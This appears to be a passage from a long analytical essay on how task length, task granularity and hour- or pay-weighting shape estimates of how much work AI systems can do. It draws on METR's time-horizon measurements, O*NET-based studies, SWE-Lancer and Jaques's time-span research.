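| GDPval, a set of professional tasks for testing AI | Experts' reports, checked by reviewers | Median 4 hours | Longest 605 hours |
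| Open-source software jobs | Recorded times | Median 1.2 hours | Longest 10 hours |
| METR's timed tasks | Timed attempts | Median 0.4 hours | Longest 18.5 hours |

Most of these differences come from how each collection was put together. The software jobs are short because the developers had to choose short ones, and METR's median is low because its collection includes many quick tasks. GDPval's tasks are longer because each one requires a complete piece of professional work. Conversations are short because people bring parts of their work to a chatbot. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the average management task takes 16.8 hours, eight times as long as in Anthropic's 2025 sample, although the two averages are calculated differently.

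None of the collections is a random sample of the work people do in a week, and most of the errors make long tasks look rarer than they are. Language models and developers underestimate how much time long jobs take, self-contained scenarios leave out sprawling jobs, and long jobs cost too much to time. The table is decent evidence that a great many tasks take less than a day, but poor evidence that few take a month.

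### One accountant's year, cut three ways

The share of short tasks depends on where someone draws the line between one task and the next. Measuring durations more accurately does not solve this granularity problem.

Take a hypothetical accountant who works 1,800 hours a year for one company:

- 720 hours on twelve monthly closes of the books, 60 hours each;
- 240 hours on the annual accounts and the audit;
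- 120 hours on the tax return;
- 720 hours on 1,440 half-hour questions from colleagues.

One analyst could list the closes, the accounts, the return and the questions as tasks. Another might divide the work into steps, so that each close becomes 20 two-hour reconciliations (checks of the books against bank statements and other records), 20 half-hour correcting entries and two five-hour reviews. The annual accounts would become 60 two-hour answers to the auditors and 24 five-hour notes, and the tax return would become 30 four-hour schedules. A third might list a single task, keeping the company's books in order.

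The last column of this table shows the reachable-share sum for a system that succeeds at 90% of tasks that take up to eight hours and 10% of longer ones.

| How the analyst cuts the year | Number of tasks | Longest task | Hours in tasks of up to 8 hours | Reachable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By step | 2,058 | 5 hours | 100% | 90% |
| By product | 1,454 | 240 hours | 40% | 42% |
| By responsibility | 1 | 1,800 hours | 0% | 10% |

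The accountant does the same work in all three rows, and so does the AI system. Only the list has changed.

Part of the swing comes from giving credit for each piece separately. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of ten hours and, as in Ord's original model, a constant chance of failure per hour. It completes a 60-hour close with probability $2^{-60/10}$, or 1.6%. If the close is split into 30 two-hour pieces, the agent gets each one right with probability $2^{-2/10}$, or 87%. The reachable share for this work rises from 1.6% to 87%, but the chance that all 30 pieces are right is still 1.6%. The higher figure is meaningful only if someone can find and repair the roughly four pieces the agent typically gets wrong, and if each piece has some use without the others.

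Real task lists mix these ways of dividing work into tasks. One O\*NET entry is to prepare restaurant bills, and a worker surveyed by Mertens and colleagues estimated that one instance took five minutes. Another entry is to devise programmes that develop future executives. Its scenario in the survey was to design a nine-month training programme, and the worker estimated that the design would take a week. If the entry had been to run such programmes, the same job would have included a nine-month task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate from O\*NET's survey that airline pilots monitor their instruments 5.26 times a day, although the entry describes continuous monitoring.

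O\*NET's entries were written to describe occupations, and there was no reason to make them all cover equal amounts of work. The Apart study's 80% therefore partly reflects how O\*NET divides jobs into tasks. That figure alone can't show that coherence matters little, because short entries can hide how much tasks depend on one another, as they do for a semester course.

### Is there a natural cut?

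The best candidate for what to count as one task is the smallest piece of work that someone cannot divide and hand over without making the result worse. To find it, someone would keep dividing a whole job until any further split had that effect.

Someone else could do most of the accountant's work in short pieces, such as reconciling a bank account from the statement and the ledger, filling in a tax schedule or answering a routine question. Correcting entries are harder to hand over, because an accountant who treats a disputed invoice as a cost in March has to treat similar invoices the same way in September and explain the choice to the auditors in spring. If the correcting entries, the reviews and the annual accounts have to stay together, they form one task of 480 hours. The other 1,320 hours, or 73% of the year, can be split up.

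This figure is more meaningful than the three in the table because it follows from how the parts of the work depend on each other, but it can still change. If the company wrote down its rule for disputed invoices and similar cases, other people could make the correcting entries and the share would rise to 80%. The share also depends on how much loss is acceptable and on who takes over, since a colleague from the next desk needs less explanation than a stranger.

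Handing work over also takes time. If each of the 2,058 steps needed a 15-minute briefing, the briefings would take about 515 hours, more than a quarter of the accountant's year. For a half-hour question, the briefing would take half as long as the work. It would make sense to stop dividing the work when explaining and checking a piece takes more time than handing it over saves. That point depends on the company, and it would change if AI made briefings quicker to write.

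Nobody knows how large the indivisible pieces are in most jobs. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, weakly guessed that most tasks could be broken into eight-hour ones. In that case, a system that could do eight hours of work and also plan the division could complete projects of almost any length. The reader found it hard to imagine a week-long piece that could not be divided. Two possible examples are the accountant's 480 hours of work and diagnosing a fault in a complex system that nobody understands yet. Both are hard to divide because people cannot write the instructions for the later pieces until they have done the earlier ones.

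Researchers could measure this by interrupting real projects at different points, passing them to new people with only the written record, and comparing the cost and quality with those of uninterrupted work. None of the collections above contains such data. Freelance markets provide a little evidence, since each listing is work that a client thought worth handing over, but they don't show the work that clients kept for themselves.

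Even without a natural way to divide a job into tasks, some conclusions still hold. A finer and a coarser task list for the same job give a range for the reachable share, and a wide range is a warning that the job's parts may depend on each other. Comparisons over time are more reliable than estimates of the share itself, because if two AI systems are assessed on the same list, a rise in the reachable share reflects the systems and not the list. Comparisons between occupations are less reliable, because O\*NET may divide a lawyer's work more finely than an engineer's. Success rates also have to come from tasks divided in the same way as the tasks they are applied to. A rate measured on self-contained assignments, with all the context supplied, fits the accountant's reconciliations fairly well but doesn't fit the correcting entries, even though each entry takes only half an hour.

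## Counting tasks, hours or pay

The Apart study found that about 80% of remote tasks take eight hours or less. Even if everyone agreed on how to divide jobs into tasks, that figure would only be a share of the tasks on a list, where something workers do every hour counts as much as something they do once a year. Short tasks can make up a small part of the work or most of it when weighted by hours or pay.

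### How often people do the long tasks

Suppose that task lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most tasks are then fairly short, but a few are very long. If the median is 3 hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.5, about two thirds of tasks take between 40 minutes and 13 hours, and one in ten takes more than about 20 hours. These values are assumptions, but they are not far from the survey by Mertens and colleagues, in which one task in ten took more than 25 hours.

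The share of tasks shorter than $L$ hours is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(L/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the median, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For eight hours the value is 0.65, and the share is 74%.

The hours that a task fills are its length multiplied by how often people do it. Suppose that frequency is proportional to $t^{-a}$, where $t$ is the length. If $a$ is 0, people do long tasks as often as short ones. If $a$ is 1, they do a task half as often when it takes twice as long. Each task then gets a weight of $t^{1-a}$. Weighting a lognormal distribution by a power of $t$ gives another lognormal distribution with the same spread and a different median, so the share of hours in tasks shorter than $L$ is

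$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(L/m)}{\sigma} - (1-a)\,\sigma\right)$$

| How frequency changes with length | Hours in tasks of up to 8 hours | Hours in tasks of over 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change ($a = 0$) | 20% | 12% |
| Half as often when four times as long ($a = 0.5$) | 46% | 3% |
| Half as often when twice as long ($a = 1$) | 74% | 0.4% |

In every row, 74% of the tasks on the list take less than eight hours. If every task were done equally often, these tasks would fill only a fifth of working time, because the 4% of tasks that take longer than a 40-hour week would fill 41% of it.

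The accountant's year shows why longer tasks are probably less frequent. A monthly close takes 120 times as long as a question from a colleague and comes up 1/120 as often, so the two kinds of work take up the same total hours, as in the bottom row. The annual accounts take four times as long as a close but come up only one-twelfth as often, so here frequency falls faster than length rises. Working time also limits one person to about 12 tasks of 160 hours each in a year, but leaves room for thousands of half-hour tasks.

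The share of time that short tasks fill also depends on the spread of task lengths. If all tasks were equally frequent, those of up to eight hours would fill 49% of the time with a $\sigma$ of 1, compared with 20% with a $\sigma$ of 1.5. Fitting the distribution to the survey's median and its longest tenth gives a $\sigma$ of about 1.7, which lowers the share to 14%. The proportion of tasks that are short varies much less, from 84% when $\sigma$ is 1 to 73% when it is 1.7. A study can therefore count short tasks quite accurately and still provide little information about the hours they fill.

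### Estimating hours from a ranking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated both the frequency and the length of nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations.

They began by converting O\*NET's survey answers into instances per day. "Hourly or more" became 7, "several times daily" became 2 and "daily" became 1. For rarer tasks they used government data on the hours and weeks that people in each occupation work. They then averaged over all respondents, counting those who never do the task as zero.

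To rank tasks by length, the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare every pair of tasks in an occupation. They discarded pairs where the model couldn't tell which task was longer, and answers to which it gave a probability below 70%. They then used the Copeland method, a voting rule, to rank the tasks from the remaining comparisons.

The last step finds durations that fit both the frequencies and the ranking. For an occupation whose tasks have frequencies $f_i$, a linear program (a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints) chooses the durations $w_i$ that

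$$\text{maximise } w_{\text{longest}} - w_{\text{shortest}}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_i f_i w_i = 7, \qquad w_i \ge w_j + \varepsilon \text{ if } i \text{ ranks above } j, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The tasks have to fill seven hours a day, which leaves an hour of a normal working day for breaks and anything that O\*NET doesn't list. The number $\varepsilon$ is the minimum gap between neighbours in the ranking. A task's time share is $f_i w_i / 7$.

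Knowing how often a worker does each task, how the tasks rank by length and that the working day is seven hours is not enough to work out the share of time each task takes. For example, a worker might answer messages seven times a day, write one report a day and prepare a plan every 20 working days, with a plan taking longest and a message taking least. If a message takes half an hour, a report one hour and a plan 50 hours, the work averages seven hours a day and plans take up 36% of it. If a message takes half an hour, a report three hours and a plan ten hours, the average is still seven hours a day, but plans take up only 7%.

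The minimum gap narrows the range of possible solutions. In 64% of occupations the gaps did not all fit into seven hours, so the researchers dropped the ranking constraints on the shortest tasks until a solution existed. Few solutions then remained. The admissible solution furthest from the one they chose was, on average, 1.5 hours a day away (the square root of the summed squared differences across tasks). Their conclusions also changed little when they chose the most even time shares instead of the widest range of durations.

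That is reassuring about the choice of solution, but less so about the durations. The gap is an assumption, and where gaps use up most of the day, durations have to rise in roughly equal steps. But in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the longest tenth of tasks took at least nine times as long as the median task. The method may therefore give too little time to an occupation's few very long tasks, which matter most here.

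Another weakness comes from multiplying averages. Say one tax preparer does eight one-hour returns a day and another does a single eight-hour return. On average they do 4.5 returns a day, and the average of their usual durations is 4.5 hours. Multiplying these gives about 20 hours a day, although each preparer works only eight. The seven-hour limit stops the total from growing like this, but overestimating the hours for one task would reduce the hours assigned to the others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Solving it would require data on individual workers, which do not exist on O\*NET's scale.

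They checked their estimated ranking with human-resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. After a short training and practice questions, these workers compared pairs of tasks and corrected the resulting ranking. Agreement between the workers' rankings and the estimated one, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human-resources managers. A $\tau$ of 0.50 means that the two rankings put about three quarters of pairs in the same order. The agreement was statistically significant in every occupation except customer service, where it narrowly missed significance. The workers did not report how many hours they spend on each task, so the check supports the ranking but does not test the time shares. The time shares correlate moderately (0.55) with those that Anthropic got by asking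 a language model directly, but both sets depend on language-model output.

The estimates give a hint of how frequency changes with task length. If long tasks were rarer in exact proportion to their length, frequency would not predict which tasks fill the most time. In 745 of the 876 occupations, the ranking by frequency had no significant correlation with the ranking by time. In the other 131, the average correlation was negative, as it would be if frequency fell somewhat more slowly than length rose. This points to the bottom row of the lognormal table, or somewhere above it. I treat this as weak evidence, because an occupation has only about 20 tasks and the equal steps may hide some of the time that long tasks take.

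### What the weights do to exposure

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their time shares to exposure ratings that follow a widely used method by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. That method gives O\*NET's core tasks a weight of 1 and its supplementary tasks a weight of 0.5. The core label explains only 1.3% of the variation in the estimated hours, so it is a poor stand-in for time.

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
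|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

A massage therapist's exposed tasks, such as planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists, make up much of the task list but take little of the day. Actuaries, by contrast, spend most of the day on a few exposed tasks, such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums, but their list also has separate entries for negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies, which AI could not speed up much.

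Across the economy, weighting by time lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements include actuaries, statisticians, economists and computer programmers. Four of the 11, including bookkeeping clerks, drop out even though their exposure rises, because the lowest score on the list goes up from 73% to 87%.

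These figures measure exposure rather than task length, so we can't use them to estimate how much of an actuary's day a short-task system could handle. They do show that, for a single occupation, the share of tasks can overstate or understate the share of time by a factor of two or more. An actuary's time is concentrated in a few analytical tasks. If those tasks are long, a short-task system would do much less of the job than a count of its tasks suggests.

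### Assuming that every task takes equally long

*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) assumes that all tasks within an occupation take equally long, so it doesn't need language-model estimates of duration. A task's share of working time is then its share of all the occupation's task instances in a year. The paper counts a task that people do hourly or more often as 2,080 instances, a daily task as 260, and a task that people do once a year or less as one.

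This works badly for the accountant. Questions from colleagues make up 1,440 of the year's 1,454 pieces of work, so they would get 99% of the time instead of 40%. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long "deep work", and they tested how much this matters by assuming that non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long.

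The test lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, including those that people do every day, so it can't show what happens when only the rare tasks are long. Bouquet and Sheffi also think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, but one of the accountant's closes takes 120 times as long as a question. They find some indirect support for their weights in wages. Occupations whose estimated time is concentrated in few tasks pay about 6% more per standard deviation of concentration, and this pattern disappears or reverses when importance ratings replace frequency. This suggests the weights capture something real about jobs, but that could be how repetitive or specialised the work is rather than how long the tasks take.

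Their data are more useful for comparing hours with pay. They multiplied the task shares by the number of full-time-equivalent workers in each occupation, and then by what each occupation earns:

| Could a language model halve the time? | Share of labour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| No | 43% | 34% |
| Yes, as a chatbot | 15% | 15% |
| Yes, with software built around it | 42% | 51% |

Replacing hours with pay raises the exposed share from 57% to 66%, because much of the work that a language model can't speed up is manual and badly paid. The change comes entirely from differences between occupations, because within an occupation the method spreads pay over tasks in proportion to their share of labour. An hour of a surgeon's paperwork therefore gets the same value as an hour in the operating theatre. If the hard, long part of a job is the reason it pays well, these weights understate its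 value.

### Does better-paid work have longer tasks?

Weighting tasks by pay instead of hours lowers a short-task system's reachable share only if well-paid work tends to come in longer tasks. In the lognormal example, suppose that hourly pay is 58% higher for tasks ten times as long. With frequency falling in proportion to length, tasks of up to eight hours would account for 64% of pay, compared with 74% of hours. The difference is noticeable but much smaller than the effect of changing the assumptions about frequency.

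The oldest research on the subject comes from Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who advised Glacier Metal, a British maker of metal parts, during recurring pay disputes. In books from 1956 to 1964, he proposed that the level of a job depends on its "time-span of discretion", the longest time someone must use their own judgement before a manager would notice slightly substandard work. He also held that people in jobs with the same time-span name about the same pay as fair, which he called "felt-fair pay", even when the jobs have nothing else in common.

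One of his examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager wants at least 30 a day and couldn't expect more than 35. If the clerk slips to 28 or 29, he falls 10 to 20 invoices behind in two working weeks, and it takes perhaps two more before the manager is sure that something is wrong. The time-span is therefore about four weeks, although checking one invoice takes between a few seconds and a little over an hour. So in simple jobs, time-span measures how long mistakes take to come to light, not how long a person takes to complete a task.

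Jaques later measured jobs with several simultaneous tasks by the target completion time of the longest one. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, tried his technique in several factories around San Francisco and criticised this reliance on a single extreme value. Jaques had found that a plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, such as installing equipment and extending the plant. In their own interviews, tasks in the actual running of a plant never exceeded a year and a half. The multi-year projects took so little of a manager's time and attention that an interviewer could easily miss them. Missing them would cause an error of at least 70% in the result.

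The plant manager's pay is hard to divide among tasks. On Jaques's theory, the five-year project sets the salary. But if the manager spends a tenth of the year on it, spreading pay evenly over hours would credit nine tenths of the salary to shorter work.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Richardson tested it in an experiment at Honeywell, an American manufacturer, described in *Fair Pay and Work* (1971). *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) gives Richardson's correlation between time-span and felt-fair pay as 0.86, from 180 observations. This correlation is very strong, but time-span and felt-fair pay both rise with rank, as do qualifications, staff numbers and budgets, so it doesn't show that people want to pay for time-span itself.

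Two later studies support other parts of the theory. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) found that the amount of work predicted actual pay among 152 public employees. Carraher and Carraher surveyed 392 business owners in Finland and Latvia. The gap between what owners earned and what they thought they deserved explained 53 to 58% of the variation in satisfaction with their pay, while their actual income explained 17 to 19%. The survey didn't measure time-span, so it doesn't show whether longer tasks earn more.

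Time-span measurement worked poorly for jobs below management. Laner and colleagues report that equally competent analysts got different time-spans for the same jobs, and that opinions on fair pay varied most among ordinary wage earners. Glacier's workers refused to let time-span replace collective bargaining or even the existing job evaluation on a trial basis. Laner and colleagues still considered it valuable for comparing senior jobs, where analysts agreed more and no other method worked.

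I think this research makes it fairly likely that better-paid jobs include longer-term responsibilities. It doesn't show that people in those jobs spend most of their hours on long tasks. A manager with a five-year project may spend nearly every day on meetings, approvals and phone calls.

### Prices for single tasks

Freelance markets avoid the problem of dividing a salary among tasks, because clients pay for each job separately. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, uses these prices. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark as having over 1,400 tasks worth more than $1 million in total. In some tasks, an AI system writes code for jobs ranging from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000, and the code is graded with tests that experienced engineers verified three times. In others, the system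 chooses the best of several technical proposals, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the original manager's choice.

OpenAI found no relationship between a task's price and a model's success rate. If price reflects engineering hours, and AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, they should have failed more often on expensive ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the first models tested, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, and earned about $403,000, or 40% of the total available. Because that share lies between the two pass rates, the model can't have solved only the cheap tasks.

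Price could be a poor measure of length, since clients also pay for urgency or scarce expertise. Length could also be a weaker cause of failure in SWE-Lancer's tasks than in METR's. If price is a poor measure of length, we can learn little from SWE-Lancer about how success falls with length, and we would need recorded hours as well as prices. If length matters less in ordinary freelance work, being limited to short tasks would reduce the work AI can do by less than METR's data suggest. We can't tell which explanation is right from prices alone, but the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects from many fields, records hours as well as prices.

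The higher score on management tasks doesn't show that management is easy to automate, either. A model had some chance of guessing right because it picked from a list, and it didn't have to write the proposals or deal with the consequences of its choice.

### Value that wages miss

A wage is what an employer has to pay for an hour of work, which can be far less than the work is worth. Suppose a company's directors spend a total of 40 hours choosing the site of a $500 million factory, and their time costs $500 an hour. A measure based on pay would count the decision as $20,000 of work. If a better site makes the factory worth 1% more, the decision is worth $5 million, 250 times as much. Whether an AI system can make such a decision will hardly affect an average weighted by hours or pay.

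Laner and colleagues saw a related gap in Jaques's measure. They preferred a measure that would add up the dollar value of all the staff time, equipment, buildings and supplies a person may commit before a manager checks. The directors would score very high on this scale even if they took only a week. It would show how much is at stake, but it would still need a separate estimate of how much better a good decision is than an average one.

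Research is the most important case, because much of its benefit goes to other companies and later generations. If most of the value of AI came from research, and research needed long-horizon coherence, the hours or wages in short tasks would be a poor guide to what a short-task system could contribute. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the idea that most of the value will come from research and development (R&D) in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025).

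They start from the growth of output per hour in the United States since 1988, about 1.9% a year. Private R&D contributed around 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public R&D contributed about as much, so together they account for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest from sources such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They argue that the most value would come from automating the work that currently receives the most total pay, which is ordinary work.

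They also expect full automation of research to come late. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, and only one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve laboratory work, equipment, coordination with other people or long projects. They say an AI system that could do all of this could already do most other jobs.

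Erdil and Barnett consider the objection that better AI systems could do better AI research, which might accelerate AI progress without any wider automation. They think this acceleration would probably stall because researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and more ideas can only partly make up for too few experiments. As evidence, they note that earlier automation of programming had not caused an explosion in research, though this covers only the tools available when they wrote.

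*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of Erdil and Barnett's economics but predicts that AI companies will automate their own research early, because AI researchers are expensive, regulation is light, and the companies know the work and have data on it. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, because the value of research depends on the best idea, not the number of bad ones. The reply adds that research on AI, chips and weapons could matter more for national power than its share of the economy suggests, and that automated chip research could create a feedback loop that Erdil and Barnett left out.

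The point about failure affects the reachable share. A system that succeeds at one research task in ten gets 10% credit in the sum. But if it can make 20 independent attempts and someone can easily recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 88%. For this kind of work, the sum could greatly understate what a system contributes. The gain from retrying would often be smaller in practice, because agents in METR's repeated runs failed some tasks every time.

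A reader commenting on the reply made the more basic objection that if AI cured cancer, the value to humanity would be far greater than anything in the economic statistics. I find this convincing as a criticism of using output to measure value. But we can't use it to decide how much weight to give research, and the same argument applies to some ordinary work, such as nursing.

Even on Erdil and Barnett's own figures, wages seem to understate the value of R&D, which accounts for about 5% of spending on labour but about 20% of productivity growth. The comparison is rough, because R&D also needs laboratories and computers, and a share of growth isn't a share of this year's output. Wages may also understate the value of other long-horizon work. Erdil and Barnett credit some growth to better management, and someone has to decide which machines and buildings to invest in.

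For example, suppose a system can do no research but 70% of all other work. If research is 5% of the total, as its pay implies, the system can do an estimated 67% of all work. If research is 20%, the estimate falls to 56%.

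## How AI success falls with task length on benchmark tasks

The reachable share depends on how often an AI system succeeds at tasks of each length, as well as on the length and weight of each task. The best-known measurements of this are METR's, mostly on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, explains how METR calculates one figure for each AI agent from a set of timed tasks.

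### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths. In early 2026 its suite had 228, from three sources:

- SWAA, 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names;
- HCAST, 157 tasks of up to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in a simulation's input files (9 minutes) or making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours);
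- RE-Bench, five research problems in machine learning, which METR counts as eight hours each.

According to Kwa and colleagues, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, but tasks that could be worthwhile projects on their own take at least about an hour. The short tasks in the suite are therefore pieces of larger work.

METR then times skilled contractors on the tasks. For the original suite of about 170 tasks, this took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. When a task has no usable human time, for example because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks.

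Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task is graded by score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. To pass a RE-Bench task, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

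Here $t$ is the human completion time, $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success, $h$ is its 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that make the observed results most likely, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar tasks. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

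Solving the equation for $t$ gives the time horizon at any success rate $q$:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $q = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is $h$. At $q = 0.8$ the bracket equals a quarter.

To find out why success falls with task length, Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, a later model, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The comparison is loose because o1 failed on harder tasks, but it suggests that horizons grew partly because models got better at changing course after a mistake.

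### What a 27-hour horizon means at higher reliability

The strongest public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. The length of task they can complete more reliably than that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length typically lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6 (a $\beta$ of about 0.87), which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

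An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. If log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the 50% horizon has to be halved 2.3 times to reach 80% success. This reduces a 27-hour horizon to about a fifth, or 5.4 hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.6, so the horizon has to be halved 7.7 times, to about a two-hundredth of its length, or 8 minutes.

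| Success rate | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 98% | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 34 seconds |

The slope of 0.6 fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. The last column is closer to the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model with a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about one hour at 80%.

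A research note from METR (March 2026) gives a reason to distrust such a shallow slope. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its results.

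METR found that giving all models the same slope predicts results on unseen tasks better than fitting a slope to each, and so did Nguyen and Fithian, which makes the 0.6 column the safer guide. But Nguyen and Fithian also found that the slope changes with task length. In METR's data, tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 8-minute figure falls between 2 and 30 minutes. If success barely changes in that range, a small error in the estimated success rate could move the 99% horizon from more than half an hour to less than two minutes.

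METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it has too few tasks. Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to one estimate in a METR note (January 2026), and the whole suite has only 228. Even with 300 tasks, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail only about three. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

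### How reliable does the work have to be?

The success rate a buyer needs depends mostly on the cost of checking. Suppose that checking an AI system's attempt takes a fraction $c$ of the time a person would need to do the task, that the check catches every failure, and that the person then starts again from scratch. Ignoring the cost of running the system, the buyer saves time on average if

$$c + (1 - p) < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > c$$

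If checking an agent's work takes a fifth of the time needed to do the task, using the agent is worthwhile at any success rate above 20%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 134 hours, if the curve holds for tasks that long.

If nobody checks, and a failure costs $K$ times as much as having a person do the task, using the agent is worthwhile only if

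$$(1 - p)K < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

If a failure, such as a wrong figure in a contract that nobody rereads, costs 50 times as much as the work, the agent needs a success rate above 98%. The January note gives 98% as the minimum for some critical, hard-to-check tasks. The same agent would be limited to tasks of this kind that are no longer than about 18 minutes.

The same agent could therefore be useful for three-week projects in one office and unsuitable for half-hour tasks in another. A system that people "can rely on" for short tasks has no single cut-off length, even if we know exactly how its success rate changes with task length.

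### Where the measurements stand

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

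Growth was slower from 2019 to early 2025, when the horizon doubled every 207 days, or a little more than tripled each year. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and the best models reached about an hour in March 2025.

By spring 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its task suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but it was measured on harder tasks, so it doesn't settle which view was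 right.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in the second half of 2027. The January note still forecast this for 2030, by extending the long-run trend. It also warns that it's unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. People usually do month-long work with others, but METR's tasks at the time were self-contained and involved no exchanges with a person. An agent that can finish a month-long project alone from complete instructions might still be unable to do a month of someone's job.

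Models are weaker on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. The November update also includes open-ended AI research tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

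One likely reason for the gap is how models are trained. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by having them attempt huge numbers of problems that a computer can mark. This is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Much of the long work in the economy has such slow feedback. A marketing director may not know for a year whether a campaign worked, and even then the sales figures could have other explanations. So the same models probably have a horizon shorter than 27 hours on management tasks.

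### Horizons in other fields

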